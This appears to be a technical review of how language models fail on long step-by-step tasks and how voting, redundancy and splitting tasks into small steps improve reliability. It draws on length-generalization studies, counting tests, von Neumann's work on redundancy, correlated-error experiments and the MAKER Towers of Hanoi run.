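Anil and colleagues found that increasing model size from 244 million to 64 billion parameters made little difference. They also fixed every string at 30 bits and trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones. The models were perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. They seem to have estimated the number of ones all at once, instead of going through the bits one by one and tracking whether the count was odd or even.

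Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on scratchpads for multiplication, but it was again near perfect on the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones. They suspected that it needed more training, so they continued far past the point where accuracy levelled off. This cost $90,000 over two runs and did not improve results on larger problems.

Showing a model the procedure in its prompt sometimes worked better. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about people flipping a coin and gave a 128-billion-parameter model a few short worked examples. The model extended the pattern to 20 flips with fair accuracy. This approach helped less with variable assignment, which the model already did poorly.

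Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shortcuts. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops and does not allow arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a string. Transformers generalized well on four tasks that have short RASP-L programs, but not on three tasks that lack them.

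The researchers also used the rule to find ways to repair the failures. For addition, they labelled matching digits and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7 with the answer b1a9. The model could then find each pair of digits by its label and work out the carry from the digit it had just written. Most models trained on sums longer than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. But adding a scratchpad lowered accuracy when the task was to find the most common symbol in a list, because the working was harder for the network to produce than the answer.

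The *inductive scratchpad* of Abbe and colleagues hides all earlier working except the latest state, much as a harness might show a model only what it needs for the next step. In the loop task, a model trained to trace paths of 6 steps failed on paths of 12 with an ordinary scratchpad but succeeded with an inductive one. The gains in the table are still far from extending to arbitrary lengths, and they can depend on details of the network. For parity with a scratchpad, *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained on lengths of 10 to 40 and tested up to 200. Changing how the network encoded positions made performance on longer inputs much worse.

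### Training on a model's own longer solutions

A model can also learn to handle longer inputs a little at a time. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small transformer on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. They then had it solve 50,000 problems one digit longer, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same method extended the length of digit strings a model could copy from 10 digits to more than 120.

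The model went from 16 digits to 100 in small steps, with each version trained on answers almost as long as those in its next test. The method works only if those answers are nearly all correct. In multiplication and in finding paths through mazes, wrong answers entered the training data and led to more wrong answers in the next round. Lee and colleagues prevented this by filtering the answers by length and by majority vote, and without that filtering the model's range on these harder tasks would have stopped growing.

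### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Transformers can fail to learn multiplication even when the input length is fixed. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to multiply 4-digit numbers without written working. It got less than 1% of products right, as did a 12-layer network.

A second two-layer network reached 100%. The researchers first trained it with the working written out, then removed a little of the working in each round until only the problem and the answer remained. The network had learned to do the steps internally. A network of this size can therefore represent the algorithm, even though ordinary training had failed to find it.

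To see where training got stuck, number the digits of both factors, a and b, from the right, starting at zero. Digit k of the product comes from the total

ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The digit is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the rest is the next carry. Digit 3 combines four products with a carry that depends on six others. The failing network quickly learned digits 0, 1 and 7, then digit 2, but never the four in the middle. When Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict ĉₖ at each position, it learned the whole task without seeing any written steps.

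*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the numbers are laid out instead. Digits that must be combined end up far apart when the numbers are written in a line, but close together on a two-dimensional grid, where a network that repeats a local operation needs only 321 parameters. The two explanations are compatible. Bai and colleagues trained their network to track a running total, and a grid makes that total easy to compute, as columns do when a person multiplies by hand.

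### Counting identical symbols

Current models still fail at counting, a very simple procedure. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan introduced a test called Stable Counting Capacity, in which a model must count the items in a string such as "a, a, a" without using tools. In their first version, a model counted strings of 16 random lengths around each target length and passed if its average error was below 5% of the target.

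*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) made the test stricter by requiring exact answers, and shortened its name to counting capacity. It asked for the count at every length in ascending order and defined capacity as the length up to which a model is right more often than not. Across 205 models, some measured with reasoning both on and off, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Shorter tests would miss the problem. In *The Position Curse* (2026), for example, Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly.

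Reasoning before answering did not help overall. Across 77 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Some models gained or lost a lot.

Dai and Fan suggest that written working fails here because the items are identical, so a model that writes "37" has no way to find the 37th item again. When models tracked four objects through a series of swaps and could record the objects by name, reasoning improved 12 of 13 models by a median factor of 4.6. Numbering the items while copying them out may not solve the problem, because the two models they asked to copy the string began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

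The first version of the work concluded that models lack general logical ability. The revision drops this claim and treats the link between counting and long tasks as a hypothesis. Counting capacity correlated with METR's time horizon after the researchers controlled for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74), but over only 24 models. Capacity also depends on the format. One frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters and to 19 when section signs did. A model that can run code can count the items with one line. The test measures how long a model can keep a count without such help, so it is weak evidence of what a system could do with a procedure of its own choice.

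### Telling a wrong procedure from a noisy one

A model may fail on long inputs because its procedure doesn't work on them, or because it makes occasional mistakes while following a sound procedure. Suppose two models both have 99% step accuracy on short problems, but one uses a procedure that fails beyond 40 steps.

| Measurement | Sound procedure with random slips | Procedure that breaks beyond 40 steps |
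|---|---|---|
| Success on 20 steps | 82% | 82% |
| Success on 40 steps | 67% | 67% |
| Success on 80 steps | 45% | Close to 0% |
| Step accuracy early in an 80-step problem | 99% | May already be much lower |

The shape of the decline distinguishes accumulated slips from a procedure that fails on longer inputs, even when the error rate per step is unknown. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the length at which success falls to 20% is about seven times the length at which it falls to 80%. In the counting test, most models fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to about a tenth of their capacity, which is too sudden for slips accumulating at a steady rate.

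Wrong answers beyond a model's limit also followed a pattern. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 such answers, and other models often guessed round numbers. But in 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was a slip, after which the model went back to counting correctly. The same model can therefore make random errors at short lengths and systematic ones at longer lengths, so an evaluator who stopped at the first error would usually have missed the systematic errors.

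If a model writes out its working, an evaluator can compare how it performs the same steps in short and long problems. Anil and colleagues made this comparison for parity. Models trained on scratchpads made mistakes on longer strings even in the early steps, which they had done correctly on short strings, so their method of finding the relevant bit did not generalize to longer inputs. When the researchers instead trained a model with worked coin-flip examples in its prompt, its error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step, as it would if the procedure were sound and the errors were random.

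Graders have to score each step on the input it received. Dziri and colleagues call a step a *local error* if the model gets it wrong from correct inputs, and a *propagation error* if the model does it correctly but starts from a wrong value. Propagation errors were usually more common, which they took as a sign that models could do single steps but not combine them. But a sound procedure would often produce the same pattern, because one early slip makes many later values wrong. The models' failure on larger problems is better evidence that the procedure was at fault.

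Final answers can also mislead by being correct when the working is wrong. For products of 4-digit and 2-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working with at least one error. The model had probably memorised some of these products, and a test that scored only answers would have counted them as successes for the written procedure.

A slower decline, like the one in the running-total test, is harder to interpret because a sound procedure may also get noisier as the context grows. To check, an evaluator can pad a short problem with irrelevant text until it matches the length of a problem with more steps. If accuracy drops by the same amount on both, the likely cause is the length of the text; otherwise, it is the extra steps.

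Repeating a procedure is worthwhile only if the procedure is sound. A model with a counting capacity of 50 can count 30 items several times and keep the most common answer, but if it counts 80 items, several of its counts may agree on the same wrong number.

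## Repeating steps and voting on the answer

Engineers call repeating a step and combining the answers *redundancy*. Much of the theory comes from John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann considered networks of simple switches that each give the wrong output with probability ε. Without correction, errors build up over a long computation until the output is no better than a coin toss. To prevent this, three copies of the network can do the same work and pass their results to a *majority organ*, a switch that outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs carry. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, or about 0.03% when η = 1%.

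But the majority organ is also a switch that fails with probability ε, so the final output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

This never falls below ε, however good the three copies are. Repeating the vote doesn't help by itself, because something unreliable must then combine the results. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) compares this problem to the question of who will watch the watchman.

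If the network repeats this triple vote at every stage, the error rate settles at a stable level only when ε is below 1/6. Above that, it drifts towards 50%. For example, switches that fail 8% of the time give a stable error rate of about 11%. Von Neumann's full proof needed a stricter limit of 0.73%, because some switches in a real network have inputs that are not supposed to agree. Each further stage also roughly triples the number of switches, so a computation 160 stages deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶.

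Von Neumann's other construction, *multiplexing*, gets below ε by carrying each signal on a bundle of N lines and never reducing it to a single line. The signal counts as a yes if at least 93% of the lines carry a yes and as a no if at most 7% do. After each operation, extra switches pull stray lines back towards the majority. This works if each switch fails less than 1.07% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines in about 3 operations in 10 billion. Multiplexing takes a lot of hardware. Shannon gives the example of replacing one switch with 60,000 to reach an error rate of 10⁻²⁰.

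An AI harness largely avoids the watchman problem because ordinary code counts the votes, and its error rate is negligible compared with a model's. With a perfect vote counter, the error rate after a vote of three is 3η² − 2η³, which is smaller than η whenever η is below one half. Repeated voting can then make the error rate arbitrarily low. The problem returns if the answers are free text and a model has to decide which ones agree. Meyerson and colleagues required exact matches in their million-step run, but suggest that a model could group equivalent answers.

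The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect for juries in 1785. In the *Condorcet jury theorem*, voters choose between two answers, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. With p at 60%, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. With p at 40%, a jury of 101 is right only 2% of the time. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) observe in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* that the error rate of a group of independent AI agents falls exponentially with their number if each does better than chance.

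### Voting until one answer leads by k

Meyerson and colleagues sample answers to a step until one answer leads every other by k votes. Using a fixed number of votes for every step would waste votes on easy ones.

Suppose a step has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p, and one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with j votes for the wrong answer and j + k for the right one. Its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. If every vote in the sequence is switched, the wrong answer wins instead, and the probability becomes pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The second probability is always ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the first. Since one answer or the other eventually wins, the step ends right with probability

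1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Each vote adds one to the right answer's lead with probability p and subtracts one otherwise, so the lead grows by an average of 2p − 1 per vote. When the right answer almost always wins, reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average.

For a task of a million steps to succeed 90% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 9.5 million times. The table gives the smallest k that achieves this.

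| Step accuracy | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Total model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4 | 4 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 200 million |
| 51% | 402 | 20,100 | 20 billion |

A model that is right only 60% of the time can therefore finish the task, but it needs about 50 times as many calls as a model that is right 99% of the time. Stricter targets add far fewer calls. At 90% step accuracy, reducing the failure rate from one run in ten to one in a million raises the required lead from 8 votes to 13. A majority vote with a fixed number of votes would need 27 at every step to meet even the one-in-ten target, because voting can't stop early when the first eight votes agree.

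### The condition for voting to work

When there is more than one possible wrong answer, the right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong one, even if it falls short of a majority. This must hold at every step. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A lead of 13 is enough for the million-step task. But if a model is right 45% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 55%, voting will make it wrong almost every time, even though it is more accurate per step than the first model.

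The cost depends on the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its most likely rival, written γ. For independent attempts and a bounded number of possible wrong answers, including this gap turns the n·log(n/δ) growth that Zhao and colleagues derive into

n log(n/δ) / γ²

The log(n/δ) factor appears because each step's failure probability must be at most about δ/n, and each extra vote reduces that probability by a roughly constant factor. The γ² appears because after m votes the right answer leads by about γm on average, while chance moves the lead by about √m. The average lead clearly exceeds the chance variation only when m is well above 1/γ², so halving the gap γ quadruples the number of calls.

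On the tasks behind their matching lower bound, where each step has two possible answers, a procedure without feedback needs at least

(n / 4γ²) · ln(n / 8δ)

calls on average. For a million steps, a gap of 0.2 and a 10% failure target, this comes to about 88 million calls. The lead-by-k rule uses about 200 million in the same case, so no cleverer way of counting votes could save much more than half of them. Only some other source of information, such as a checker, could do better.

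### Errors that repeat

Von Neumann assumed that every switch fails at the same constant rate, and admitted that this was unrealistic. The assumption also failed when Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry out chains of arithmetic on 16-digit numbers. The error rate averaged 4.9% per step but varied sharply from step to step.

Such variation creates *correlated errors*, which tend to occur together across repeated attempts, models or checks. The table below compares two hypothetical models, each with a step accuracy of 95%. Model A's errors are independent slips. Model B always gives the same wrong answer at a random 1% of steps, and its errors at the other steps are independent slips.

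| Procedure on a 100-step task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Voting to a lead of 2 | 76% | 31% |
| Voting to a lead of 4 | 99.9% | 37% |
| Unlimited votes | 100% | 37% |

Model B can't get past 37% because that is the chance that a task has none of the bad steps (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the right answer sometimes came up at those steps but wasn't the most common answer, a single attempt might succeed by luck, and voting would remove that chance. Neither step accuracy nor the success rate of a single pass shows whether a system resembles A or B.

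### Programs written independently

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether these programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs.

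But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Such faults appeared across both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

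Voting would still have helped. Their counts are enough to calculate how often at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together.

| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Three programs voting, as observed | 37 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1 |

The vote makes failures about 19 times rarer, but someone who assumed independence would expect them to be more than 600 times rarer. When reliability has to be extremely high, overestimating the benefit by that much matters more than the benefit itself.

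Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about software research, compares the results. Coding agents from five vendors wrote 23 programs each in Pascal, Python and Rust to the 1986 specification. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been 6 joint failures in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. There were actually 426, 424 and 424. The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their excess of joint failures was larger than the students' in two of the three languages.

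A shared specification may cause some of these faults, since an ambiguous sentence can mislead every reader in the same way. Knight and Leveson doubted that this explained their results, because they had already corrected the ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed. The wording of a prompt is seldom tested that thoroughly.

### How closely language models' errors agree

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured shared errors on 1,189 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, used search results to decide whether each event had happened. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they fall on exactly the same questions.

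Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual vote reached only 82.9%, half a percentage point above the best single model. All three models agreed on a wrong answer for about 114 questions, compared with about 7 expected from independent errors.

Some of this correlation came from the evidence rather than the models. All three models received the same search results, and they tended to be wrong together when those results left out the crucial fact. When asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, for example, all three wrongly answered no, and none of the ten articles they received mentioned him. Giving each model its own search might have made their errors less correlated.

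Agreement still helped predict whether an answer was right. Unanimous answers were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% for split votes. On almost half the questions, the models were unanimous and also reported high confidence, and those answers were right 98% of the time. So voting can help identify which answers need another method, even when it rarely corrects them.

Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota blames on confident but wrong models persuading the others. The revisions explain little of the fall, because models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of two right answers out of about 80. Most of the loss must have occurred before the models saw one another's answers, perhaps because the debate used different prompts.

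Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models. The models checked factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that might be common misconceptions. In their theory, each vote depends on a hidden score, partly shared by all voters and partly private to each one. They write ρ for the correlation between two voters' scores.

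When the same model judged an item again, the median correlation was 1.00, so a majority of three samples was barely better than one. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that voting helped only slightly in their running-total test. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. Li and Hai's figures are not directly comparable with Kota's, because they are correlations between hidden scores rather than observed errors. For models about as accurate as Kota's, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.36. Kota's models were therefore more alike than Li and Hai's typical pair, as one would expect when they all read the same evidence.

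Extra votes average out the private part of the score but not the shared part. If every voter has the same accuracy p, above one half, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the error rate of an unlimited majority vote is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Correlation between scores | Error rate with voters who are 80% accurate | Error rate with voters who are 99% accurate |
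|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 0.13% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |

If each step is 99% accurate and errors have a correlation of 0.6, unlimited voting would cut the error rate per step more than sevenfold, but a chain of 1,000 steps would still succeed only about 26% of the time. Voting alone can't reach arbitrary reliability, because any correlation above zero leaves some error that more votes can't remove. However, the correlations in this study come from fairly hard judgments, and errors in small mechanical steps may be much closer to independent.

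The correlation between models' votes can also differ between good and bad items. If the models tend to approve the same bad items, unanimous approval is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, and a simple majority may not be the best rule. Li and Hai used half of their items to choose how many approvals to require and tested the choice on the other half. Accounting for the relative harm of false acceptance and false rejection reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a majority vote. Also modelling the correlations brought the total reduction to 16%.

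### Making errors less alike

A harness has to make the right answer the most common one at more steps to get past the limit set by correlated errors. Suppose that at one step, a model's usual prompt gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, while two other prompts each give the right answer 80% of the time. If the harness takes many votes using only the usual prompt, it will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. If it divides the votes equally among all three prompts, the right answer gets about 63% of them and wins.

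Mixing prompts or models can also make the vote less accurate. If the usual prompt is right 90% of the time and the other two only 20%, the right answer's share of the votes falls to 43%, and it loses if the wrong votes agree. In Kota's experiment, the best single model was right on 95% of 80 questions about elections, but the majority vote was right on only 91% because the other two models sometimes outvoted it.

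**Varied prompts.** In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give copies of a model different roles. One looks for the shortest solution, one verifies each step, and one tries unconventional methods. Their system raised the pass rate on the VitaBench benchmark from 29.5% to 45%. But it also tests and reviews the candidate solutions and combines them into a new answer, so this gain doesn't show how much the roles reduced correlation. On a set of short programming problems, using three reviewers instead of one raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.8%, far less than a formula for independent reviewers predicts.

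**Different models.** The evidence for this remedy is better, but the benefit is limited. In Li and Hai's data, switching from repeated samples of one model to models from different families lowered the typical correlation from about 1 to 0.6. For voters who are 80% accurate, that would cut the error rate from 20% to 14% at best. Choosing models by family or vendor also doesn't reliably provide diversity. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between being in the same family and making the same errors on bad items. Measuring how often particular models fail together is safer.

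Methods that work differently should have different weak points. For instance, a program that counts the items in a list won't lose its place, as a model can. Knight and Leveson recommended choosing the differences deliberately, just as hardware designers look for faults that could affect every copy at once and change the design to avoid them. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for language models. The coding agents' programs had almost the same number of joint failures in all three programming languages, which suggests that superficial differences do little to prevent them. However, those counts compare programs within each language, so they don't show whether a panel of programs in different languages would do better.

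A harness can also split the task into smaller steps until the most common answer to each step is the right one, as Meyerson and colleagues aimed to do.

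## Splitting a task into small steps

Voting works best when each vote covers a small piece of work. Two attempts at a single step usually match, but two attempts at a long solution rarely do, because a slip anywhere makes them differ.

Suppose a task has n steps and each vote covers a piece of m steps. An attempt at a piece is right with probability pᵐ. The likeliest wrong version has a mistake in just one step, with a probability of at most (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The ratio between these two probabilities is the same for every m, so larger pieces need about the same winning margin, k. But as pieces grow, more and more attempts contain mistakes that no other attempt shares, and those votes are wasted. Meyerson and colleagues derive the expected cost, counted in steps that the model writes out:

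n·k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

The growth is n log n with one step per vote and exponential in m with larger pieces. The table applies the formula to a million-step task that must succeed 90% of the time.

| Steps per vote | Steps written at 99% step accuracy | Steps written at 90% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 million | 10 million |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 23 million |
| 100 | 8.3 million | 250 billion |
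| 1,000 | 47 billion | about 3 × 10⁵² |

At 99% accuracy, pieces of ten steps appear to take slightly less compute than single steps, but only because the formula counts a single wrong answer competing with the right one. A piece of ten steps can go wrong in ten places, and counting them all removes the advantage. The formula also favours large pieces by assuming that a model is as accurate in the middle of a long piece as at the start.

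### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested single-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, using a system called MAKER. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, reports that Apple researchers had found that reasoning models solved small versions of the puzzle but failed completely beyond about eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) later gave models an explicit algorithm for a 10-disk version and found that their failures were consistent with small random errors accumulating. Voting can remove such errors.

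MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the harness copies the winning reply into the next prompt.

To choose a model, the researchers measured error rates on a random sample of steps and projected the cost of having a 95% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, had by far the lowest projected cost, although OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable. Error rates barely changed as the number of disks grew, so small tests gave a fair estimate of the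 error rate in the full run.

The run needed a lead of k = 3, according to the projection. At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly the rate for the model's shorter answers, a lead of two would leave about one wrong move per run, and a lead of three about one in a thousand runs.

The run took at least 3.1 million calls, and all 1,048,575 chosen moves were right. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so later rounds added almost nothing to the total number of calls.

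### Discarding suspect answers

MAKER also discards answers that show signs of confusion and asks again, which the researchers call *red-flagging*. It rejected any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one example, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, found three "legal" moves when there should have been only one according to the instructions, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

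Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but accepting them made correlated errors more common. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The researchers found many more of these double errors when they accepted long answers and used a program to repair bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number.

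If a share v of answers passes the filter, the system must generate 1/v times as many answers on average, so a filter is worthwhile only if it improves the remaining answers enough to justify the extra computation. A length limit could also remove correct answers on steps that need more reasoning.

Some wrong answers also show no outward sign of confusion. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The third peg held eleven disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In some answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These answers were in the right format and listed all 20 disks.

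The right answer won partly because the wrong votes were split. MAKER counts two votes as the same only if both the move and the new position match. The sample answers that chose the wrong move put disk 13 in different places in the list. A line of code that checked for a disk on top of a smaller one would have rejected both positions.

### What the researchers supplied

The model carried out each move, but people designed the procedure around it. They supplied:

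- the strategy, which says to move disk 1 clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone;
- the definition of a step as one move;
- the information passed forward, which is the previous move and the position of every disk, in a fixed format;
- the voting rule and the method for choosing k;
- the rules for discarding answers, including a test that each new position contains disks 1 to 20 exactly once.

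They also knew the right answer to every step, which let them measure error rates before the run. Someone facing a new task often lacks these answers and would have to estimate step accuracy another way.

The run is therefore evidence about following a procedure, not about building one. Meyerson and colleagues separated planning from execution because mixing them makes it hard to tell why a system failed. Cognizant likewise describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan and calls planning and idea generation the next step.

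That is a sound reason for the design, and the strategy was probably not the hard part, since models most often suggested the same one when the researchers didn't provide it. Pushkin and Abbé note in *LEAD* (2026) that models that fail at the puzzle can also write a short program that solves it. MAKER's models had no tools because the researchers wanted to know how far repeated model calls could scale, but a test of procedure building would have to allow such a program, since it is the most sensible procedure for this puzzle.

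### Steps that voting can't fix

Pushkin and Abbé found a much shorter task on which single-step voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other on a row of 2n + 1 cells and have to swap sides by sliding or jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, and in each call the model made one move and wrote out the new board.

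The table gives the share of runs that solved the puzzle. Voting continued until one answer led by three.

| Model and puzzle size | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
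| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle at sizes 14 and 16 but never at 15, so length can't explain the failure at 15. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. Its typical mistake was to drop or add a piece when copying a long row of identical pieces, much like the failures in Dai and Fan's counting tests. In the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks.

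Pushkin and Abbé propose LEAD, a method that gives the model a little more context at the difficult steps. LEAD first takes several single-step votes and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves twice, once from the current position and once from the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the current move.

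This helps because a model can be more likely to get a step right if it starts a move or two earlier. On the hardest step at size 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Splitting a task into the smallest possible steps is therefore not always best. LEAD did at least as well as voting in 10 of 11 combinations of model and size, but at size 13 with o4-mini it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

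Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces or the cells, which may be a simpler remedy, but they didn't test it. They found that different models struggled with largely different steps, so a vote among several models might also work.

Smaller steps can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), researchers gave models a correct plan for answering questions that depend on several facts. A model sometimes answered correctly when asked directly but failed when it followed the plan, because it didn't know one of the intermediate facts. Its direct answer probably came from a shortcut.

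These failures are a reason for caution about claims of near-perfect reliability in business. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the AI vendor Lyzr that splits work such as checking invoices into small actions and takes votes across several models. The paper reports that five votes per action cut the error rate from 5% to 0.11%, and that adding votes in disputed cases cut it to 3.4 errors per million.

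The five-vote figure is almost exactly what the paper's formula for independent errors predicts, and 3.4 per million is the manufacturing standard that gave the system its name. But the paper also reports a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different models. With that correlation, its formula for correlated errors would allow an error rate of about 0.4%, more than a thousand times the reported 3.4 per million. The reported rates therefore add little to what the theory implied.

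### Information lost between steps

The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split because each call needs only the previous move and the position of the disks. In most tasks, someone has to decide what information to pass on, and a later step may need something that an earlier one left out.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this loss in 21 open-weight models of up to 24 billion parameters. They split maths problems into fixed stages, such as listing the quantities, writing an expression and computing the answer. Each stage saw only the previous stage's output in one version, and also saw the original problem in the other.

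| Procedure on competition-style maths problems | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole problem | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| Four stages, original problem always visible | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Four stages, only the previous output visible | 15.0% | 45.0% |

The missing content caused the loss. On a set of arithmetic word problems, showing later stages a copy of the problem with nearly all its words blanked out recovered none of the loss. For Gemma-3-12B, this split was also harmful in itself, because it did much worse than a single call even when later stages could see the whole problem.

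Small changes to what a stage passes on made a large difference. In a three-stage version, one stage had to list the numerical quantities in the problem. Telling it to include "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7. When only one stage could see the original problem again, showing it to the stage just after the one that dropped information helped most. Showing it to the stage before the information was dropped gave slightly worse results than not showing it again at all, for all seven models tested on the competition-style problems.

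Voting can't restore information that is no longer in the prompt, because every vote on a later step starts from the same incomplete input. The model may also fill the gap from memory. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) describes a procedure in which one call transcribes a document and another reviews it from the transcript alone. When the document cited famous earlier work, the second call added plausible, often true facts that weren't in the document. On very long documents, the review also left out content for lack of room.

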